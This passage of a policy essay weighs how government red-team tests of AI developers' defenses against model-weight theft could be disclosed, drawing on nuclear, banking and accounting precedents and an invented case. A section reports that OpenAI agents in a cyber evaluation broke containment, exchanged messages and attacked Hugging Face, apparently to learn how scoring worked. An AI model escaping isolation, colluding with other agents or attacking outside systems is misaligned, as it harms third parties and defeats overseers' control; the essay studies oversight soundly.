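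CAISI is in a much weaker position than the Pentagon test office, whose director has some independence by law. CAISI has no permanent basis in law, and its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. In November CAISI had no permanent head, and two former officials told AP that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people hope that closer ties to the White House will bring CAISI more money and attention, but such ties also make it easier for political officials to stop a report.

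### The secret testing framework

In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release, but did not publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that nothing required the government to release test results or the companies to disclose that they were taking part.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argued on the group's behalf that the government was choosing, without oversight from Congress, which companies could release products. This is a plaintiff's account of a framework it hasn't read, and the White House calls participation voluntary. But companies may find it hard to ignore a review by a government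 that also buys their products and can restrict them.

The White House science office quickly released the first documents, 132 pages with almost everything redacted except the names of two officials, according to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. On October 30, the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release another 30 records, totaling 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the refusal came despite an agreement with the group in September.

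The government had to list what it withheld and why. The table is based on the summary of that list in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an article on a small news site.

| Withheld record | Length | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31, 2026 | 7 pages | 1 (classified), 3 (protected by another statute), 5 (internal deliberation and legal advice) |
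| Draft executive order on AI security, May 24, 2026 | 7 pages | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies about "trusted partners" cleared to use a model before release | 46 pages | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

The list is more informative than the 132 redacted pages. It shows that the framework is seven pages long and that the government was already clearing particular customers for early access in June. The companies have a plausible commercial reason to want the messages kept secret, because the messages drew on confidential customer lists that the companies had supplied. That reason is weaker for the framework, which sets rules for a whole industry.

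The claim that the framework is classified also deserves scrutiny. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* quotes a White House spokesperson who defended the secrecy in September by saying that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The remark doesn't prove that the framework was unclassified at the time. A court could ask when officials classified it, because if they did so only after the request arrived in August, Obama's order required a senior official to take part in or direct that decision.

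For Exemption 3, the government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects certain security information that companies share with the government. It would probably cite the same law if someone requested the results of a red-team test on an AI developer. Those results would also contain business information covered by Exemption 4. They would therefore have more legal protection than many reports on civilian agencies have had since *Milner*.

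### Britain and the European Commission

The British institute, UK AISI, publishes results on American models and names them. It ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. An earlier evaluation also named Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. These publications weaken the argument that American results must stay anonymous, at least for models already known to be powerful.

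UK AISI also compares open models, whose weights anyone can download, with models whose weights companies keep private. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as private models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. This gives a rough idea of how long keeping weights secret is useful. If an open model will match a private one within half a year, stealing the private model mainly gives the thief a head start, though six months could matter a great deal if the model is unusually good at breaking into networks.

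The European Commission has the clearest legal route to information about developers' defenses. Under the EU AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The Commission could begin enforcing this duty on August 2, 2026, and that month it sent requests for information on security practices. Companies answer by describing their own defenses, so these requests are questionnaires rather than tests. But the Commission can fine a company for giving incorrect or misleading information, so the answers should be more reliable than voluntary statements.

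The Act also lets the Commission evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do it, if the documents aren't enough. It provides for access to the model, including its source code, but doesn't expressly allow a red team to attack the company's networks. The Commission would probably need the company's consent for that.

| Publisher | What it has made public | Who decides on release |
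|---|---|---|
| CAISI | A few model evaluations, mostly of named Chinese models | Formally the center and NIST; since June 2026 the White House too, according to unnamed officials |
| White House | The existence of a testing framework | The White House, subject to the courts |
| UK AISI | Named evaluations of American and Chinese models | The institute, though it needs developers' cooperation to test unreleased models |
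| European Commission | That it has requested information on security | The Commission, within the AI Act's confidentiality rules |

### What developers may redact

Developers also publish their own security documents, and several laws now regulate what they may leave out. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which must cover how they protect unreleased model weights from theft or tampering.

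The company may redact this text where necessary to protect any of the following:

- its trade secrets
- its cybersecurity
- public safety
- the national security of the United States

The company may also redact information to comply with federal or state law. In the published version, it must describe the kind of information it removed and justify the removal, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

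The duty to explain redactions serves readers better than the practice of the Pentagon test office, whose articles don't mark deletions. But the company judges whether its own cuts are justified, as TSA did with the audit of Kennedy airport, and the redaction clause doesn't require anyone outside the company to check them. An investigator could demand the full text later, which may discourage the worst abuses. Customers have to rely on the company's explanation to know whether a missing paragraph described a clever defense or revealed the lack of one.

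SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. The definition includes theft of model weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a company's most valuable model and no one was killed or injured, the company would not have to report it under this clause. The state must protect incident reports from public records requests and, starting in 2027, publish anonymous yearly totals. Those totals will have the same drawback as GAO's pooled findings, probably to a greater degree because there are few frontier developers and incidents.

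New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Under the version that legislators passed in June 2025, the public would have received a safety plan with the company's redactions, while state officials could have requested a copy with only the redactions that federal law required. This resembled GAO's paired reports on civilian agencies. Later amendments brought the act much closer to California's approach.

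Unlike SB 53, Illinois's SB 315 requires an audit. An auditor could compare the redacted text with the original and check whether the company follows its plan. To judge how well the company protects its model weights, though, the auditor would need technical staff and access to the company's networks, because defenses that sound good in a plan may not work.

The EU AI Act's confidentiality rules apply mainly to the authorities. Officials who receive information must protect trade secrets, source code and security interests, and may ask only for what they strictly need. This makes it easier for companies to answer the Commission's questions frankly, but the public may never see the answers. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to publish summaries of their safety documents where necessary to deal with serious risks, but they may leave out details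 that would weaken their defenses or reveal sensitive business information.

### Outside reviewers who saw more

Some private reviewers have published findings on material that the public can't see. The most detailed case followed a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. On August 26, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation was scored.

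METR named OpenAI and published its report within seven weeks of the attack, much faster than CISA publishes its advisories. The report shows that a reviewer can describe a serious failure at a named developer without explaining how to repeat it. It is more relevant to developer security than an ordinary model test, because OpenAI had failed to contain its own agents. But a company that learns to stop its agents from breaking out could still be vulnerable to intruders trying to steal model weights.

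In 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work. METR had access to material that Anthropic withheld from the public version, so it could judge whether the redactions changed the conclusions. Readers of the Kennedy airport audit had something similar in the inspector general's letters, but Anthropic allowed METR's review voluntarily and could refuse one next time.

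An outside reviewer's freedom to publish its findings depends on its contract with the developer. When METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organization, reported more independent terms for its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned. It said that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and that the two sides agreed in advance on a payment that did not depend on the result. A reviewer that hopes for repeat business might still soften its conclusions, but under these terms the company cannot edit them.

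### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

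An external auditor could be a real improvement if the company let it test the defenses around the weights. News accounts of the accord mention no duty to allow such tests, publish the auditor's findings or send them to Congress. AP reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies, and that companies can limit independent evaluators' access or stop using them. Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asked what role was left for government testers if companies were also supposed to set up or hire their own. For model tests, government and company testers can overlap and check each other. The question is more urgent for developer security, because there is no publicly known government test to compare an auditor's work with.

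Later steps have not filled the gap. In October Trump appointed the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, and the White House has commissioned a report on AI risks from the President's science and technology advisers. Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In December *AI #197*, an issue of thezvi's widely read newsletter, mentioned that OpenAI had announced it would allow "at least some form of embedded evaluators". An evaluator working inside a company could see far more than one who receives a finished model. How much the public learns will depend on whether the evaluator may examine the company's networks as well as its models, and publish without the company's approval.

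## Which form of disclosure would suit government tests of AI developers

If a government red team tried to steal a developer's model weights, someone would have to decide who may read the result. A good rule would meet five criteria:

- The published text gives attackers little help.
- The company comes under pressure to fix its faults.
- Congress learns enough to act.
- Developers stay willing to cooperate.
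- The public has good reason to trust the results.

No disclosure rule can fully meet all five aims. Naming a company puts pressure on it and lets Congress know whom to question, but it also gives the company a reason to keep testers out. Denying help to attackers matters most while a fault is unfixed, because nobody can take back stolen model weights. Once the company fixes the fault, the case for secrecy is much weaker.

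### How AI developers differ from the bodies tested so far

There are few frontier AI developers. Only five companies take part in the American scheme for testing models, and a test of defenses would probably start with the same five. They are private companies, so unlike a federal agency, they can refuse a test. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, the President is unlikely to have the power to force AI companies to have their models reviewed. Congress could presumably pass a law requiring it.

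AI developers compete with each other, so one company's bad result can help its rivals win customers. Because their products are similar, a thief who wants a leading model can target whichever company guards its weights worst, whereas a spy who wants to disable a particular fighter aircraft can't switch to another.

The government that would test these companies also buys from them. An agency that relies on a company's models has a reason to want a good result, or at least to keep a bad one from being published. But it could also require a test as a condition of its next contract.

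Developers change their systems within months, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They add that governance and safety culture change more slowly than software settings. A verdict on whether a company keeps its weights apart from the rest of its network might therefore stay accurate longer than a verdict on one of its models, but it would still become outdated much sooner than a verdict on a warship.

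### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, has tested their defenses with mock attacks since 1991, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). A mock adversary force tries to reach safety equipment and simulate destroying enough of it to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel pool, while the plant's guards try to stop the attack. NRC inspectors study the site first and design the attack around its possible weaknesses. The NRC inspects each plant this way every three years.

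The Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to report the results and any repairs to two congressional committees every year, in classified and unclassified form. The public version for 2025, *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, covers 33 exercises in 18 inspections. The guards' defense was effective in 30 exercises, marginal in one and ineffective in two. The NRC does not say which plants had the poor results.

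The NRC (2026) told the committees in its letter that it had nothing classified to report for 2025. It put the details of each finding in a second, nonpublic enclosure marked "Official Use Only" and asked the committees to limit access to people with a need to know. An aide could presumably read that enclosure without a clearance. The NRC also makes sure that a plant with a fault has temporary protection, such as extra armed guards, until the fault is fixed.

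For each power plant, the NRC publishes whether its security findings were "Green", meaning of very low significance, or worse. This comes close to a named verdict. But all eight ineffective exercises between 2018 and 2025 led to Green findings, so those plants received the same color as plants whose guards won. The NRC may have had good reasons for each rating, but the color rates the fault behind the failure, and the public can learn little from it about whether a plant's guards would defeat an attack.

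Pooling also works badly for the two facilities that process highly enriched uranium, BWX Technologies in Virginia and Nuclear Fuel Services in Tennessee. The NRC names both and reports three violations between them, all in access control, so anyone who knows one site's record can work out the other's.

Trends in the totals are also hard to interpret. Security findings fell by 48 percent in 2025, but readers can't tell how much of the drop reflects better security and how much reflects less inspection. The NRC attributes much of it to fewer findings in areas such as cybersecurity, and also to a change in how it inspects. In June 2025 it told inspectors to check only the minimum required sample, and a government shutdown that autumn reduced the number of inspections.

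On April 2, 2026, the Commission approved describing exercise outcomes in terms of learning and correcting weaknesses, according to *Staff Requirements*, a memorandum by its secretary (Safford, 2026). Plant operators will do more to design the attacks, and after the 2026–2028 cycle the NRC will only observe an exercise that the operator runs. The revisions cut security inspection resources by about half, the law firm Morgan Lewis reported in *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). A safety advocate quoted by Oil & Gas 360, an energy news site, called the end of agency-led inspections a failure of the government's responsibility to protect Americans. The Commission told its staff to adjust oversight promptly if performance declines, but staff may find a decline harder to notice when operators run the exercises.

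### CBEST tests of financial firms

British regulators use a program called CBEST to test the cyber defenses of important banks, insurers and other financial firms. The Bank of England's 2024 *CBEST Implementation Guide* contains the current rules. A regulator writes to a firm to request a test. The firm hires one accredited company to study its likely attackers and another to imitate them, normally on the systems the firm uses every day. The process takes about 9 to 12 months.

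To keep a CBEST test confidential, the firm chooses a code name for the project and removes technical details, such as server names, from the reports before the regulator sees them. The Bank of England describes CBEST as "not a pass/fail test". The regulator comments on the firm's repair plan rather than giving a grade, then follows the repairs for six to 12 months or longer.

The public learns only the common themes. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic*, last updated in January 2026, pools 13 assessments and describes weaknesses such as passwords in unprotected spreadsheets and helpdesks that didn't check who was calling. It counts 469 successful tactics across the tests, but not how many firms had each weakness or how many had an important service that testers could have disrupted. A security manager can use the list to check her own network, but a member of Parliament can't tell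 from it whether any bank has serious security problems.

CBEST has a useful safeguard against firms that try to look better than they are. Testers must report a firm to the regulator if they suspect that it has excluded vulnerable systems, warned its security staff about the test, or pressed for a positive report. AI developers would have the same temptations.

The nuclear and financial models both rely on a regulator with power over the companies it tests. The NRC can fine a plant's operator or order the plant to shut down, and British regulators supervise financial firms as they fix the weaknesses that tests find. No American agency has comparable authority over the security of AI developers. If the government copied only the limited public reporting, it would keep results secret without the supervision that makes up for that secrecy.

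### How weak anonymity is among five companies

The table compares a test of five developers with a test of a hundred agencies. The first three rows assume that exactly one organization failed and that each was equally likely to be the one. The last row assumes, for illustration, that each has an 80 percent chance of failing, independently of the others.

| | Five developers | A hundred agencies |
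|---|---|---|
| Chance of guessing which one failed | 1 in 5 | 1 in 100 |
| The same, after three that passed say so | 1 in 2 | 1 in 97 |
| Facts needed to identify it, if each fact rules out half the list | 3 | 7 |
| Chance that all of them fail, so that the total exposes everyone | 33 percent | About 1 in 5 billion |

The second row is probably the most important in practice. A company that passed would want its customers to know, and each announcement shortens the list of companies that might have failed, so people can soon infer which ones did from their silence. The government could forbid announcements in the test agreement, but companies that did well would have reason to resist that clause, and their staff might talk anyway. Rivals that passed can also work out who failed more easily than outsiders can, because each can rule itself out.

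The three facts in the third row are easy to disclose by accident. Mentioning the victim's cloud provider, the city where its engineers work and the month of a product launch might be enough to identify it. CISA's advisories sometimes give more details than this, but the organizations they describe belong to a much larger group.

Retests can also reveal which company failed. If the government reports two failures among five companies, retests only one company, and then reports one failure, anyone who knows which company it retested can tell that the company failed the first time.

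### One invented result in six forms

Suppose a red team tests five developers in one year. In March, an employee of Larkfield, a fictional company, opens a phishing email from the testers. They use her login to reach a server where engineers assemble software, find a storage key there, and use it to copy a harmless file as large as the model's weights out of the network. An alarm goes off on the second day, but an analyst dismisses it as routine. Larkfield replaces the key at once but needs until August to separate its software servers from its weights. The testers also reach the weights at one other company but fail to reach them at the other three.

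The table gives the public text that each form of disclosure might produce. All of the wording is invented.

| Form | What it would print |
|---|---|
| Named verdict with a classified annex | "Larkfield did not protect its model weights against a capable attacker. It should separate its development systems from its weights. Details are in the classified annex." |
| Pooled audit | "We tested five developers. Our testers reached the model weights at two of them." |
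| Unnamed case account | "The team phished an employee of an AI developer and used her login to enter a software server. A key on that server opened the storage that held the weights. An analyst had dismissed an alarm on the second day." |
| Redacted full report | "On March [removed], the team entered [removed] with an employee's login. A key in [removed] gave it access to Larkfield's model weights. Larkfield's analyst closed the alarm without investigating." |
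| Nuclear model | "We conducted five exercises. Three defenses were effective and two were ineffective. Larkfield's security status is Green." |
| CBEST model | "Developers that left keys on poorly protected servers were more exposed to theft. They should consider stronger separation between networks and better alarms." |

Larkfield would get a green status if the government rated failures the way the NRC has rated ineffective exercises since 2018. The next table shows what three readers learn, including the senator, who reads only the public text.

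| Form | Attacker | Senator | Investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named verdict | Whom to attack, but not how | Whom to question | Larkfield's most valuable asset was open to theft |
| Pooled audit | Two of the five are weak | The problem is common enough for a law | Any one company has a 40 percent chance of having failed |
| Unnamed case | A method that worked | How the failure happened, but not where | What to ask every developer |
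| Redacted report | Whom to attack, and roughly how | Whom to question, and about what | The same as the senator |
| Nuclear model | Two of the five are weak | The number of failures, and a misleading status for Larkfield | False comfort about Larkfield |
| CBEST model | Common weaknesses, most of them already familiar | A topic for a hearing | Almost nothing about any one company |

Removing Larkfield's name from the case would protect its reputation better than its model weights, because an attacker who reads the case in April can try the same method on all five companies. Phishing five companies takes little more effort than phishing one. For a group this small, testers should leave out the attack route or wait until all five companies have checked for the same fault.

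Publishing the three-sentence named verdict in April would direct attackers to a company that will remain exposed until August, even though the verdict doesn't describe the attack route. By September, publishing it would do little harm. A senator on the relevant committee could read the annex much earlier, and her colleagues could use the verdict once it was public.

The redacted report gives the public the best grounds for trust because readers can see where text was removed, but it is also the riskiest form of disclosure. It contains both the developer's name and the red team's attack route, so a single careless redaction could reveal both to an attacker. The report would also contain trade secrets throughout, and the developer's rivals would read it closely.

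The pooled audit is unfair to the three secure companies because investors have to suspect all five equally. The CBEST text avoids this but puts almost no public pressure on Larkfield to act quickly. It would work well alongside another form of disclosure, as advice for smaller developers that nobody has tested.

### Published proposals

The most detailed proposal comes from Brundage and colleagues, who want private auditors to examine developers' safety and security with deep access to confidential information. They include theft of models among the risks to audit. Their plan has several versions of each report:

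- The company's board and executives receive the full text, and in some cases regulators do too.
- Other employees and relevant government bodies could receive a lightly redacted version.
- The public gets a summary of the scope, the conclusions and how much confidence they deserve. The auditor attests that the company's summary is fair.

An arbitrator, or later a standards body, would settle disputes about redactions. This would have helped at Kennedy airport, where TSA ruled on objections to its own markings. The company could correct factual errors in a draft, and the auditor would record the company's responses. Findings would expire when the conditions behind them changed, so nobody could keep advertising an old clean result.

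Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for how far readers can rely on an audit. At the lowest level, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company gives them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels aren't yet feasible. A named verdict would be more useful if it stated its level of assurance, because "no serious fault found" means little if the testers saw only what the company chose to show them.

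Their plan leaves Congress in a weak position because it doesn't guarantee legislators the full report, and the company publishes the summary. They also acknowledge the danger that auditors will depend on the companies that pay them, and want an official body to inspect the auditors and revoke their credentials if necessary. A government red team wouldn't depend on the company's money, but it would need protection from political pressure.

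A bill introduced in Congress in September 2025 would instead make testing compulsory. The Energy Department would run red-team tests and give developers formal risk reports, and companies that refused to take part would owe at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The tests would mostly cover ways to misuse a model, so Congress would have to add simulated attacks on the company's own network. But the penalty would secure cooperation more directly than any promise of secrecy.

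RAND, a policy research organization, looked for lessons on protecting AI developers in seven American security regimes, covering industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It warned that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and create barriers for small firms. Disclosure rules can have the same effect, because a large company can survive a published failure that would frighten off a small one's investors. The government might therefore start with the few companies whose model weights are most valuable.

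### Three objections

Critics of publication can argue that a published failure invites attack. This objection is stronger for AI developers than for weapons programs, because an attacker can choose among five similar targets and a theft cannot be undone. The usual reply is that capable attackers are already trying all five, so announcing a failure without revealing how the testers got in helps them little. That is probably true of the major intelligence services, but a smaller group that can make only one serious attempt would benefit from knowing which company failed. Delaying publication is therefore a better answer than denying the risk, though it depends on the company finishing its repairs before the result is published.

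If Larkfield missed its deadline, publication would expose an unrepaired fault, but further secrecy would reward the delay. Requiring temporary protection, as the NRC does, could avoid both problems. Larkfield could cut its software servers off from the weights until the permanent repair is ready. This would slow its engineers' work, which would also give the company a reason to finish the repair.

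The opposite objection is that secrecy protects lax firms. Defenders of confidential testing can reply that regulators can press companies in private, and that companies will show testers more if they expect privacy. Both claims are plausible for CBEST, but outsiders can't easily check them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) describes this difficulty in auditing, another industry with few firms. The inspection results of the four largest American accounting firms had improved greatly, but the public couldn't tell whether the firms had done better work or their regulator had become weaker, because the regulator's internal processes are not public.

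The White House's model-testing framework has a similar problem. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) pointed out that customers won't know which tests a model faced, what counted as a pass, or how the model compares with others. The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* reported that an official declined to explain how the government would disclose results. A company could advertise that it took part, and buyers might mistake participation for a good result.

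Developers are most likely to object that publishing results under a company's name would deter cooperation. A company might refuse a voluntary test, or agree to one but keep the testers away from its weakest systems. Companies already let the British institute publish named evaluations of their models, but this is weak evidence that they would accept named reports of security failures. A report that a model is unusually good at hacking also advertises the model's ability, while a report that testers could have stolen the model has no such benefit.

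Congress could prevent companies from refusing the test by making it compulsory, and agencies could require it in their contracts. If testing stays voluntary, the government could at least publish which companies declined. It is harder to detect when a company has narrowed the test than when it has refused, so each verdict should state what the testers were not allowed to attack. A general statement, such as "The company excluded the systems that store its weights," would warn a senator without showing an attacker a way in.

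### Mixed designs and what they depend on

Accounting already has a rule that combines confidentiality with a deadline. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Its *Remediation Spotlight* explains that, by law, the board's criticisms of a firm's quality controls stay secret if the firm addresses them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months of the inspection report. On September 1, 2026, the PCAOB (2026) released further parts of two reports because quality control problems had not been fixed in time.

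The rule gives firms a clear reason to fix problems, but its record is mixed. In February 2025 the board published criticisms of Deloitte from inspections in 2021, a delay of at least three years. It was the fourth time in a row that the board had found such problems at Deloitte and at Grant Thornton, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Criticizes Deloitte, Grant Thornton for Quality Control Issues*. Talks between a firm and the board about repairs can prolong the process. A similar delay would make a verdict on an AI developer nearly useless, because the company would have replaced its models several times by then.

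According to the PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms*, publication under this rule reflects whether the firm made enough effort and progress on particular criticisms in those 12 months, and is not a broad judgment of the firm. Under the same rule, an AI developer that left its weights exposed every year but repaired each fault in time would never have those faults published.

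The table compares this rule with four other designs.

| Design | What the public learns | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Full report to cleared overseers at once, named verdict after six months | Every result, with the company's name | Companies can make most repairs in six months; overseers act in the meantime; a law or contract keeps companies in the program |
| Named criticism only after a missed deadline | Faults that a company failed to fix | The regulator judges repairs strictly and quickly; the public doesn't need to know about repaired faults |
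| Named status at once, pooled results, details for committees | A grade for each company | The grade reflects the test; a bad grade doesn't guide attackers to an open fault |
| Confidential results, public themes | Common weaknesses | A regulator has the power, skill and will to force repairs |
| Company summary with an auditor's attestation | The company's account, which an outsider has checked | Auditors are independent of the companies that pay them; someone fair settles disputes over redactions |

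The first design fits the five criteria best. Overseers learn about a dangerous fault while they can still act on it, and the public eventually learns how every company did, including those that passed. The promise of publication also gives Larkfield a reason to finish its repairs, however strict the regulator is. Six months is a judgment, but it would have been enough for Larkfield and is at the short end of the time British regulators expect repairs to take after a CBEST test. A company that had to rebuild a data center might need longer.

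For this design to work, the full report should go to the relevant committees of Congress and to GAO as well as to the testing agency, because an agency that buys Larkfield's models has a conflict of interest. The testers should also state when they ran the test and whether a retest confirmed the repairs. Congress would also have to require publication by law, since the government could probably refuse a Freedom of Information Act request for the results.

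Extensions are the most difficult detail. Someone other than the company and the testers should decide on them, and each should have a fixed end. But with only five companies, a missing verdict is easy to notice. If four verdicts appear in September and Larkfield's doesn't, attackers will conclude that something is wrong at Larkfield. The government could avoid this by testing the companies at different times of the year and keeping the dates secret until it publishes each verdict. The overseers would then know when Larkfield's verdict was due, but outsiders wouldn't.

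If testing remains voluntary, the first design may fail because companies leave the program. The accounting rule would then be the better choice, since a company can keep its name out of the public record by making its repairs. The public would learn less than it would from a full set of verdicts, but more than if companies were not tested at all. The government could later move to publishing every verdict, once a law or its own contracts gave companies a strong reason to take part.
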